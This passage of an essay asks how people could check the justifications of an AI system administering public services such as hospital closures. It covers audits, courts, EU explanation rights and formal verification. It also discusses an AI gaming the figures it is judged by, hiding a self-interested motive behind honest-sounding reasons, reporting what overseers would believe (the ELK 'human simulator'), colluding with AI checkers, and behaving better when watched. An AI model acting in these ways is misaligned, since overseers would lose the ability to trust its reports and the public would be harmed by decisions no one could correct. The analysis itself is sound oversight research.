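Results can replace reasons only if someone can measure them without relying on the ruler. According to Rost, Raz limits his account to cases where people can still assess an authority's performance independently. Central banks meet that condition. Rost thinks Raz's account is the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI government, but that it gets harder as the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs grows.

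He gives two reasons. An AI administrator may change so much at once that nobody can say what would have happened without it. It can also predict how each policy will affect the figures by which people judge its work, and can shape those figures without being dishonest. If it searches thousands of plans for the one with the lowest predicted death rate after surgery, it may well find one in which surgeons decline to operate on the frailest patients, whose deaths are then left out of the figures.

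Human managers have found such tricks too, and auditors have learned to look for them. Rost argues that radical superiority would start a regress. To trust the administrator's results, people need independent evaluation, which requires good measures. To know whether a measure still reflects what they care about, they have to understand how each new policy affects that connection. The administrator understands this better than they do, so they would have to ask the administrator.

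The regress affects some measures less than others. Nobody needs superhuman ability to know that a fall in total deaths is good, and an independent registrar can count deaths. But total deaths may be too crude a measure to show whether the hospital plan worked. Say the region has a million people, of whom 100,000 would normally die over ten years. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance alone will typically move that total up or down by about 300, which is too much for the 60 deaths the plan averts to be detected. Even combining 30 such regions wouldn't settle the matter, because the plan would avert 1,800 deaths and chance would typically move the total of 3 million by about as much.

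A narrower measure would be much more sensitive. Suppose auditors count only deaths after surgery, with 2,000 expected in each region over the decade, and the plan's whole benefit appears there. Across 30 regions, the fall in deaths would be about seven times the typical chance variation. But this measure leaves out people who die in the ambulance, and surgeons can improve it by refusing difficult cases. The overseers therefore have to choose between a measure that is hard to manipulate and one sensitive enough to detect a benefit of this size.

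### Why the hospitals have no record

Even with honest figures, a useful record consists of many similar decisions with known results, and the closures are a single decision. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the region over the ten years if all 12 hospitals had stayed open, so nobody can directly count the deaths that the plan prevented or caused. Other regions offer a comparison, but they have different roads, staff and patients. The administrator would also fit each plan to its region, and much of its advantage over human planners may come from doing so. The better it does this, the less anyone can infer about its thirty-first plan from the 30 before it.

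The results also take a long time to appear. If the administrator reorganised its first region in 2030, nobody could fully check its ten-year forecast until 2040. By then its developers would probably have replaced it several times, and any good record would belong to a system no longer in use. The government could look at ambulance times after a year, but these are only part of the forecast. The surgical teams might take several years to improve, so a good plan could look like a failure at first.

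The region can't easily undo the decision. Researchers stopped giving people beta-carotene capsules when they turned out to do harm, but if deaths on the road rise three years after the closures, the surgeons will have moved away and the health service may have sold the buildings. An excellent record on smaller decisions gives little assurance against a rare disaster of this kind, because confirming that a risk is small takes very many trials.

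Other public decisions suit the view much better. Sætra suggests letting AI control traffic lights and speed limits. A city could compare journey times and accidents on streets with and without the system, and switch back within a day if accidents rose. The hospital region could test ambulance dispatch similarly, by letting the administrator direct crews in half its districts for a few months. On Raz's account, residents could then have good reason to obey the administrator when it sends an ambulance, but no comparable reason to let it close their hospital.

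## The view that expert auditors should receive the justification

The residents can't test a ten-year forecast, and nobody can run the closures as a trial. But a panel of health economists, surgeons and statisticians could spend six months on the administrator's file and reject the plan if the file didn't convince them. Some people therefore think the AI administrator should give its full justification to reviewers like these, and citizens should rely on the reviewers.

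Most people already live with arrangements of this kind. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose statisticians rerun the analyses, while patients get a leaflet. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) points out that decision-makers also rely on expert opinion in virtually every policy area.

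The best argument for expert review is that a government has to give up fewer good plans when its checkers are more competent. In the earlier example, the best plan would avert 60 deaths and the best plan that citizens could follow would avert 40. Suppose that trained reviewers with six months to spare could verify a plan that averts 55. Requiring a checkable plan would then result in five additional deaths instead of 20. Unlike people who judge a plan by its results, the reviewers could also stop a bad plan before anyone closed a hospital.

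Residents would still get a short account of the reasons. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht think this is usually better for public acceptance than opening up the whole process. They describe a television sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details and says only "Computer says no", and they argue that showing him an inscrutable algorithm would make the scene more absurd. But they are writing about whether people accept decisions, and somebody still has to check whether the decisions deserve acceptance.

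### The agency that left out airbags

In the United States, judges do part of this work. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court reads the reasons the agency gave at the time and the *record*, meaning the evidence the agency had in front of it. It then decides whether the evidence supports the reasons, not whether it would have made the same decision. One example is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*.

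In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts to all new cars, in stages, by the 1984 model year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency cancelled the order. It explained that it had expected airbags in about 60% of cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly of a kind that owners could unhook and leave unhooked. It said it could therefore no longer predict that many more people would wear belts, and it didn't think the uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion.

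Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued. The justices listed the ways in which an agency can fail. It can rely on factors that Congress didn't mean it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, give an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reach a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. All nine agreed that this agency had ignored something important. If the problem was that people could unhook the belts, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not written a sentence about that option. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because surveys in its own record showed that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts.

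Lawyers defending the cancellation gave the court reasons for rejecting airbags, but the justices refused to consider them. Under a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency itself gave for it, so lawyers can't supply better ones later. Instead of ordering airbags, the court sent the question back to the department, which in 1984 issued a new rule requiring automatic protection unless enough states made wearing seat belts compulsory.

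The justices didn't need to be engineers to ask their question, and reviewers of the hospital plan could ask a similar one. If the administrator argues that surgical teams are too small, they could ask whether it considered merging the teams and keeping all 12 emergency departments open.

This method depends on finding gaps, though, and a very capable author will leave few. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that even when judges look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

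### What a person can demand under European law

The European Union gives individuals affected by a decision rights to explanation. The main judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the assessor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given some of her socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, so the Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the information was false.

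The Viennese court appointed an expert, who listed what the company ought to disclose to the woman it had scored. She would need the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check what the company told her, she would also need a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

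The CJEU instead said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, concise and clear enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The CJEU's standard mainly makes the explanation legible, whereas the expert's list was designed to make it checkable. The customer's case shows that a concise and clear explanation can still be false.

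The judgment does provide for a more competent reader in one situation, when a company believes that the information includes a trade secret. The company must then inform an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The person may then get the summary while a reviewer sees the rest, much as supporters of expert auditors propose for the hospital plan.

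These rules can still apply when a human signs the decision. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person can demand a clear explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

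It is hard to say when this right begins. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amendments that postponed many duties came into force on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III don't apply until 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a government or company could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then and the right doesn't yet cover any of them. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

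Neither right would do much for the town that loses its hospital, because both protect the person a decision is about, and closing a hospital isn't a decision about any particular resident. Article 86 would be more useful to a patient whose emergency call an AI system had ranked as low priority. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, who warned that explanations and appeals don't work if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are supposed to protect.

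### Auditing the system instead of the argument

Caputo proposes new law for AI in American government, where agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of it. He describes a *capability-accountability trap*, in which governments need technical sophistication to deal with new technology, but this sophistication makes it harder for courts, legislators and the public to see whether they are acting well. He dates the trap to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate railways. Judges couldn't assess its economics, so they settled for checking whether it had sufficient evidence and had followed proper procedure. Later generations added more procedures, which have slowed government down without showing whether its decisions are good.

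Caputo thinks AI could end this pattern, but only if the effort needed to check decisions grows more slowly than their complexity, and he accepts that his proposal fails otherwise.

Agencies that rely on an AI system in making rules or deciding cases would have to add a *Model and System Dossier* to the record. It would cover:

- what the system does, and how much discretion officials keep;
- where its data came from;
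- how well it performs, including for different groups of people;
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found;
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse;
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limits;
- every change to it;
- which officials are responsible;
- what the contract with the supplier allows auditors to see.

If an update significantly changed the system's results, its reasoning or its effects on particular groups, the agency would have to revise the Dossier, announce the change and explain what effects it expected. This would matter for the hospitals, because closing three of them might take several years and the developer could replace the model partway through.

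Under what Caputo calls *deference to audit*, courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system properly and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed.

Caputo rejects making agencies translate each AI decision into reasons a court can evaluate. He thinks this would show only that an agency can write a plausible explanation. His alternative suits benefit claims, where a system makes thousands of similar decisions and auditors can count its mistakes. It suits the hospital plan much less, because the closures are a single decision. Caputo wouldn't let an AI system make such a decision anyway. When a choice depends on values, he wants the system to set out the trade-offs and who would gain or lose, and elected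 institutions to choose. A government that did give the choice to an AI administrator would need both an audit of the system and a justification of the plan.

### Checking an explanation against the law

Software can already do a little of the reviewers' work. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a program that checks Californian counties' explanations of their decisions about CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations into logical rules, each labelled with its section number, and translates the county's explanation into the same notation. A second program, called a *solver*, then looks for contradictions between the rules, the facts of the case and the explanation, and names the rules involved in any it finds.

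For example, one county stopped a single person's benefits because their gross income was over the limit. The income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but left the explanation unchanged, the solver reported a contradiction and pointed to the income rule.

The researchers did the same with 50 cases from the state's appeal records, testing each in its original and reversed form. The solver gave the right answer about 98% of the time. It was worse at identifying the relevant rule, scoring from 0.51 on income cases to 0.83 on citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

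This was an easy test, because a reversed decision contradicts its own explanation. A careless county is more likely to get someone's income wrong or overlook an exemption than to make that kind of error, and the solver can't detect a wrong figure if it takes that figure from the file. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also say that a failed check shows only that the explanation is inadequate, and the decision may still be right. The language model could misread a regulation too, although each translated rule could be reused in every case once a lawyer had checked it.

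The method could confirm that the hospital plan respects the legal limits on travel time and the duty to consult residents, but it can't check the number of deaths. Computers can also check much longer formal proofs, but somebody first has to state the premises formally, and a forecast of surgical outcomes can't be stated that way.

### What the hospital file would contain

A filing for the three closures could combine these approaches. It would need at least:

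- **Final reasons.** The administrator would have to defend the plan on these and couldn't substitute better ones after a challenge. It would write a ten-page version for residents and a full one for reviewers, who would certify that the short version was faithful to the long one.
- **Costs**, as a spreadsheet that an accountant can recalculate.
- **Legal compliance**, with the rules in a form that a solver can test and the travel time from every address before and after the closures.
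- **The forecast of deaths**, with its data, its method and the assumptions that would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong. The file would also predict earlier results, such as ambulance times 12 months after the first closure, so that the government could cancel the other two if the first went badly.
- **Rejected plans.** Reviewers could score all 220 ways of closing three hospitals with a model of their own. For other kinds of plan, the administrator would present the strongest rival and explain why it lost.
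- **Value judgements**, such as how many longer journeys it treats as equivalent to one death, and which elected body approved that figure.
- **Caputo's Dossier** for the system that wrote the plan.

Reviewers could verify the costs and the legal claims almost completely. They could check the forecast only for bad data and unreasonable assumptions, and they couldn't confirm that no better plan exists.

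The government could drop that last claim, because a plan doesn't have to be the best possible one to justify replacing the present arrangement. It could ask the health ministry's staff to draw up the best plan they can, and then ask the reviewers whether the administrator's plan is better than both the ministry's plan and the present arrangement. If the reviewers are right that it is, the region gains, even if a better plan exists.

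### Depending on auditors

The residents would still rely on people whose work they can't check, so Pamuk's complaint that transparency mainly empowers experts still applies. But relying on auditors is less worrying than relying on the administrator, because residents can find out who the auditors are, who pays them, how often they reject a plan and whether rival experts agree with them. This kind of information is much less useful for judging an AI administrator.

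*State Farm* suggests another safeguard. Insurers challenged the agency over the missing option because they had a financial interest in safer cars and could afford good lawyers. The town that loses its hospital has a strong motive to challenge the decision but probably can't afford to, so the government should pay for a team of experts that the town chooses. Otherwise, the only people who read the whole file may have no particular reason to find fault with it.

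Even excellent auditors might not win public consent. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power over them is rightful, and argues that safety audits and good performance don't produce this belief by themselves. He points to social media companies, which gave far more people a way to publish while the public increasingly questioned the companies' right to decide who gets heard. People also want reasons they can follow and a real chance to have a decision reconsidered. Abiri accepts that explaining every decision may not be feasible, and suggests that published principles, short plain-language letters and effective appeals can substitute. The residents' version of the hospital file would help win consent, as long as someone with the power to change the plan hears their objections.

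### Auditors who stop saying no

Auditors can also come to serve the organisation they are supposed to check. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator. Regulators are tempted to delegate like this because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Auditors would be even more tempted to rely on an AI administrator, which would have more information about its plan than anyone else and could answer every question immediately. Auditors short of time might ask it what to examine.

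If judges presume that audited decisions are reasonable, a captured auditor weakens the court as well. Caputo wants several layers of review, with audit units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems that affect people most. He also wants contracts that guarantee auditors access to information that suppliers may claim is secret. To catch officials who approve whatever the machine recommends, he suggests monitoring how quickly they approve its recommendations and how often they disagree.

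A government could test the auditors directly. Airport security services hide fake weapons in luggage to see whether screeners find them. Officials could send auditors hospital plans with deliberate errors and publish how many the auditors approve. This would measure soundness, which approval rates can't do. But people would design these errors, and an auditor who finds all of them might still miss one hidden by a more capable system.

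### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

In 2018 the US Commerce Department decided to ask about citizenship in the next census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court reviewed the decision the following year. Documents and testimony showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The court found the official reason contrived and sent the decision back.

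Judges rarely have evidence like this, and the rule that agencies must defend a decision with the reasons they gave when making it doesn't ensure that those reasons are sincere. After losing *Chenery* in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result with a different justification, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947.

The administrator's real reasons matter less if reviewers have confirmed that the hospital plan is better than the alternatives, but reviewers can't measure everything precisely. Suppose 15 plans meet every legal and financial requirement, and their forecast results are too close for anyone to tell which is best. The administrator could pick one because it gives the most work to the company that built the administrator, and then write an honest and convincing case for it.

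Reviewers could use Lazar's test for discrimination by rerunning the administrator with one thing changed, such as which company would get the contracts. They can't do that with a human minister. Caputo recommends this sort of test for AI systems that explain their own decisions, because their explanations may cite factors that had no influence. He also hopes researchers will learn to read a system's reasoning from its internal workings, but says current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

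The government could also take the final choice away from the administrator by letting the residents vote on the 15 plans or by picking one at random. A hidden motive would then have much less influence on which plan is chosen. The administrator would still decide which 15 plans to submit, so the reviewers would need to be able to add some of their own.

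## The view that people cannot check a policy they could not devise

Some AI safety researchers argue that people who couldn't have found a plan usually can't tell whether it is good. A government would want an AI administrator because it could find plans that people can't, so its plans would often be ones people couldn't check. If they are right, it makes little difference whether the justification goes to residents, a minister or a panel of professors. They also doubt that it helps much to show that auditors can catch every error their colleagues planted in a hospital plan, because those are errors people think of.

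Eliezer Yudkowsky put this case bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Several of his points concern plans made by a system more capable than people:

- It searches options that people never consider, so they can't foresee what it might propose.
- Its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so nobody can tell from reading a plan whether the consequences will be good.
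- Its plans are better than ours because it knows things we don't. If people can work out every effect of a plan in advance, he says, the system is weaker than they are in that field.
- If it wants to deceive people, it can choose what they see, including how capable it appears to be.

He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who receives the correct design for an air conditioner. The drawing shows every part, but that person wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody had discovered yet.

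That reader could still build the machine and see at once that it works, but he wouldn't learn what happens when the refrigerant leaks. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for about 40 years before chemists worked out, in 1974, that they damage the ozone layer. Testing a thing shows whether it has the effects people know to look for, but may show very little about its other effects.

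Yudkowsky has in mind much bigger plans than hospital closures, such as a single action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He also accepts that a superintelligence might not beat a person at noughts and crosses. His claim is stronger for subjects that are more complicated and less well understood, and a regional health system is fairly complicated.

But his claim that only a weak system makes plans people can work out seems wrong as it stands. A club chess player can verify a forced checkmate that a computer found, even if he would never have seen it himself, because his opponent has only a few legal replies at each step. But he can't verify the same computer's advice to push a pawn when the benefit will appear 40 moves later. The computer is equally far ahead of him in both cases, so the difficulty of checking depends on how many possibilities he has to follow. The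 hospital plan contains some claims that are easy to check and some that are hard.

### What a system knows and what it reports

People may not be able to get around this by asking the administrator whether its plan is good. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explained why in 2021. It calls the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to tell people something it has worked out that they can't see for themselves.

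The report, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical vault with a diamond in it. An AI system runs the doors and alarms, and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the lens, the guards still see a diamond. To predict the video correctly, the system has to keep track of the theft and the picture, so it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

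The three researchers then imagine training a *reporter*, an added component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The trainers use cases where they know the answer, but two quite different reporters would get all of those cases right. An honest reporter translates what the system has worked out. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people, and the trainers can't include such cases because they don't know they have been fooled.

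Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If the trainers labelled some cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people's errors are regular enough to predict, so any system that learns to predict human ratings perfectly has learned the errors too.

In the hospital region, the administrator might predict that after the closures some elderly people will stop calling ambulances because of the wait and will die at home, and that doctors will record the cause as old age. No official would find these deaths in the figures. If the administrator has learned to say what a well-informed official would conclude, it will answer truthfully about costs and travel times for years and then report that the closures have saved lives. Rost expects it to understand officials well enough to do this, and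 warns that the usual relationship between a legislature and an agency could reverse, with the system understanding its overseers far better than they understand it.

This is a worst-case thought experiment, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu didn't find a system that behaves this way. They showed that training on questions people can already answer doesn't guarantee honest translation, though honest translation might turn out to be easier to learn than simulating a person. They also considered remedies, such as favouring the simpler or faster reporter, and for each they described a situation in which training could still produce the human simulator.

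### Christiano's reply

Christiano helped pose this problem, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he calls Yudkowsky's general claim about checking probably wrong and "clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't match experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a referee can check in weeks, and an engineer who could never have invented the jet engine can measure its thrust.

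He also doubts that the systems will be as alien as Yudkowsky expects. They might understand roughly what people understand, only better, or have a weaker understanding but think much faster. People could follow each step of a fast thinker's plans if they had time, so those plans would be much easier to check than the air conditioner designer's.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward signal that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart system to pursue as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training in which the evaluator giving the reward gets smarter along with the system. In an AI government, that would mean giving auditors AI help that improves as the administrator does. Researchers have tried versions of this by training strong models to convince weaker ones, and by having models debate in front of a judge. Yudkowsky objects to relying on AI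 checkers because sufficiently capable systems could make a deal with each other at our expense.

I expect Christiano is right that checking most research is easier than doing it, but checking may still not be easy enough. If a plan contains the equivalent of 1,000 years of expert work, and checking takes 1% of the effort, reviewing it would still take ten years of expert work. His evidence also comes mostly from authors who weren't trying to deceive referees. Even with such authors, psychologists spent years building on findings that other laboratories later failed to reproduce, and the work of an administrator with a hidden motive would be much harder to check.

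The reviewers only have to establish that a superhuman plan is better than the present arrangement and very unlikely to end in disaster. Yudkowsky is right that they can't work out all its effects, but they may need to know much less than he wants them to.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Computer scientists have a precise version of Christiano's idea. Suppose the region wants to station 20 ambulances at 20 of 100 possible sites, so that every address is within 15 minutes of one. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the sites, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 17,000 years to go through them all. Cleverer methods are much faster on many maps, but nobody knows one that is fast on every map. A computer can check a proposed list of 20 sites, though, by working out the drive time to each address.

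*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way. Most experts believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released what it says is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any method for solving one of these problems must be. Even if the disproof is right, finding solutions could still be much harder than checking them.

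The example of NP supports Christiano less than it seems to, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. It is no evidence of how many public decisions are like that.

Negative claims are generally harder to check. If the administrator says that 19 ambulances would not be enough, it can't prove this by producing an example. But if 20 villages are so far apart that no site could serve two of them, a list of those villages proves that the region needs at least 20 ambulances. Many maps have no such list, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for all of them.

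A checker who can ask questions does better than one who cannot. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. To test her claim, he holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if she gets 20 in a row right, he can be almost certain that the balls differ in colour, even though he cannot see the difference.

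This is a simple *interactive proof*, in which a weak checker questions a strong *prover*. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a checker with modest computing power can use random questions to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it would take. Such a checker could therefore verify the claim that 19 ambulances aren't enough.

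For this claim, the checker and the prover would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They write a formula that gives 1 for a set of 19 sites that covers every address and 0 for any other set. The claim is now that the total over all possible sets is zero.
2. In the formula, 1 means that a site has an ambulance and 0 means that it doesn't. But the formula also has a value if somebody puts in 7,342.
3. The prover states how the total depends on the number for the first site. The checker confirms that the results for 0 and 1 add up to the total the prover claimed.
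4. The checker picks a random number for that site, and the prover has to defend the total that its own statement gives for that number. They do the same for each of the other 99 sites.
5. Every site now has a number, so the checker puts all 100 into the formula and compares the result with the prover's last figure.

The prover and the checker do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number. A prover who lied about the first total almost always has to lie again at each step to stay consistent, and the checker catches the last lie by doing a separate calculation. The checker asks 100 questions instead of examining more than 10²⁰ sets.

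Shamir's theorem holds against any prover, however clever, so a gap in ability doesn't by itself make checking impossible. But it depends on conditions that government rarely meets. The claim must be exact, the checker must have a formula that it trusts and can calculate for itself, and the prover must not know the random numbers in advance. An honest prover must also do an enormous amount of work to learn the true totals. An administrator that found an excellent plan by a clever but incomplete search doesn't know whether a better one exists, so it couldn't prove that its plan is the best, by this method or any other.

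### What a checker could settle about the hospitals

The legal limit on travel time is much like the ambulance problem. If the region has 400,000 addresses and nine remaining hospitals, a computer can easily look up all 3.6 million journeys. An accountant can recalculate the costs, but they include a builder's estimate for the new wards, and nobody can verify that the builder will keep to it. A clerk can confirm that the consultation meetings took place, but if the law requires "adequate" consultation, a court may have to decide whether it was adequate.

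Reviewers can check the data behind the forecast of deaths and test individual links in its reasoning, for instance by finding out whether surgical teams elsewhere improved after hospitals merged. But they can't check how the links will combine in this region over ten years, or whether the administrator left something out.

People could instead look at how often the AI's earlier forecasts failed. Suppose they want 95% confidence that its plans go badly wrong less than once in 1,000 times. A system that fails once in 1,000 times on average has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of getting through *n* cases without a failure, which is 37% for 1,000 cases and 5% for about 3,000. So they need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

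A region of a million people might make 3,000 emergency calls in a couple of weeks, so the government could quickly collect this evidence for an ambulance dispatcher. It couldn't do so for hospital closures. If the administrator had reorganised 30 regions without a disaster, the same calculation would only rule out failure rates above about one in ten.

Even 3,000 cases are enough only if somebody would notice each failure, the cases are independent, and the next case resembles them. Yudkowsky would add that the system must not behave better when it knows it is being watched.

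There is usually no short proof that a plan is the best one possible. The 220 ways of closing three hospitals are few enough to compare, but the plan also moves wards, and if it distributes 200 of them among nine hospitals, the number of possible arrangements has 191 digits. Optimisation software can often prove something weaker, for example that no arrangement would avert more than 63 deaths, which would show that a plan averting 60 is within three deaths of the best possible. But the proof would rely on the forecasting model that produced both figures, so anyone who doubts the model has no reason to accept the conclusion.

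No proof can settle how much extra travel a saved life is worth. A resident who cares more about access than the administrator does hasn't made a demonstrable error. The administrator can still prove how its plan compares under any given trade-off. If the plan averts 60 deaths compared with the present arrangement and adds 300,000 hours of travel over ten years, it is better for anyone who would accept more than 5,000 extra hours of travel to avert one death, and worse for anyone who would accept fewer. Voters could choose how many hours to accept, since the threshold is just 300,000 divided by 60, which an accountant could check.

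### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that a result is true without understanding why. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. However long the proof is, a person only has to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the intended one.

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff take responsibility for the work's correctness but say that the model produced the arguments. An official who signs an AI administrator's plan would be in a similar position, except that she would have no Lean proof of the plan's forecast.

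On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

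The title gives a smaller number because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction in it. The company also revised 14 others.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about proofs without Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. If that paper has a Lean proof, he can be confident of the result without understanding it, but if it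 doesn't, he has neither a formal check nor an explanation he can follow.

Like the panel reading the hospital file, human experts are checking a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI says its model has found for part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics. A committee of five physicists won't release the proof until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

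The best-studied case so far is the model's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether solutions always stay well behaved, and in September OpenAI announced a proof that they don't. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. These figures fit Christiano's claim, but they are the company's own.

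But the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They found, for example, that the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, which measure how sharply it varies, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They also found a bound whose statement and argument both differ. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs.

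In their simplest example, they wrote a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof factored the polynomial incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence that the written proof was correct would have been misled.

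Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical language is in general harder than the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer that for every program. But their result concerns an automatic method that would resolve every possible ambiguity. A specialist can still compare one theorem with its formal version. Somebody has to make that comparison, but it is much less work than checking the proof.

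An AI administrator could cause the same confusion by submitting a formal proof for the computer and a readable argument for the public. The computer would check only the proof, so the readable argument could still be wrong. The formal statement could also fail to capture the law's purpose. Suppose the government requires that every resident live within 45 minutes of an emergency department, and a programmer translates this as 45 minutes from any building on the official list. A plan that kept one department on the list but opened it only from nine to five could pass with a valid proof, even though people who went there at night would find it closed.

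### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed extending this kind of certainty to the physical world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
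- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The proof may only limit the probability of a bad outcome. For the hospitals, the government could demand proof that the chance of more than 20 additional deaths in ambulances in any year is below one in 1,000. People would then have to judge the model and the specification instead of following the administrator's reasoning. They could test the model on past years before seeing any plan, and reuse it for the next plan.

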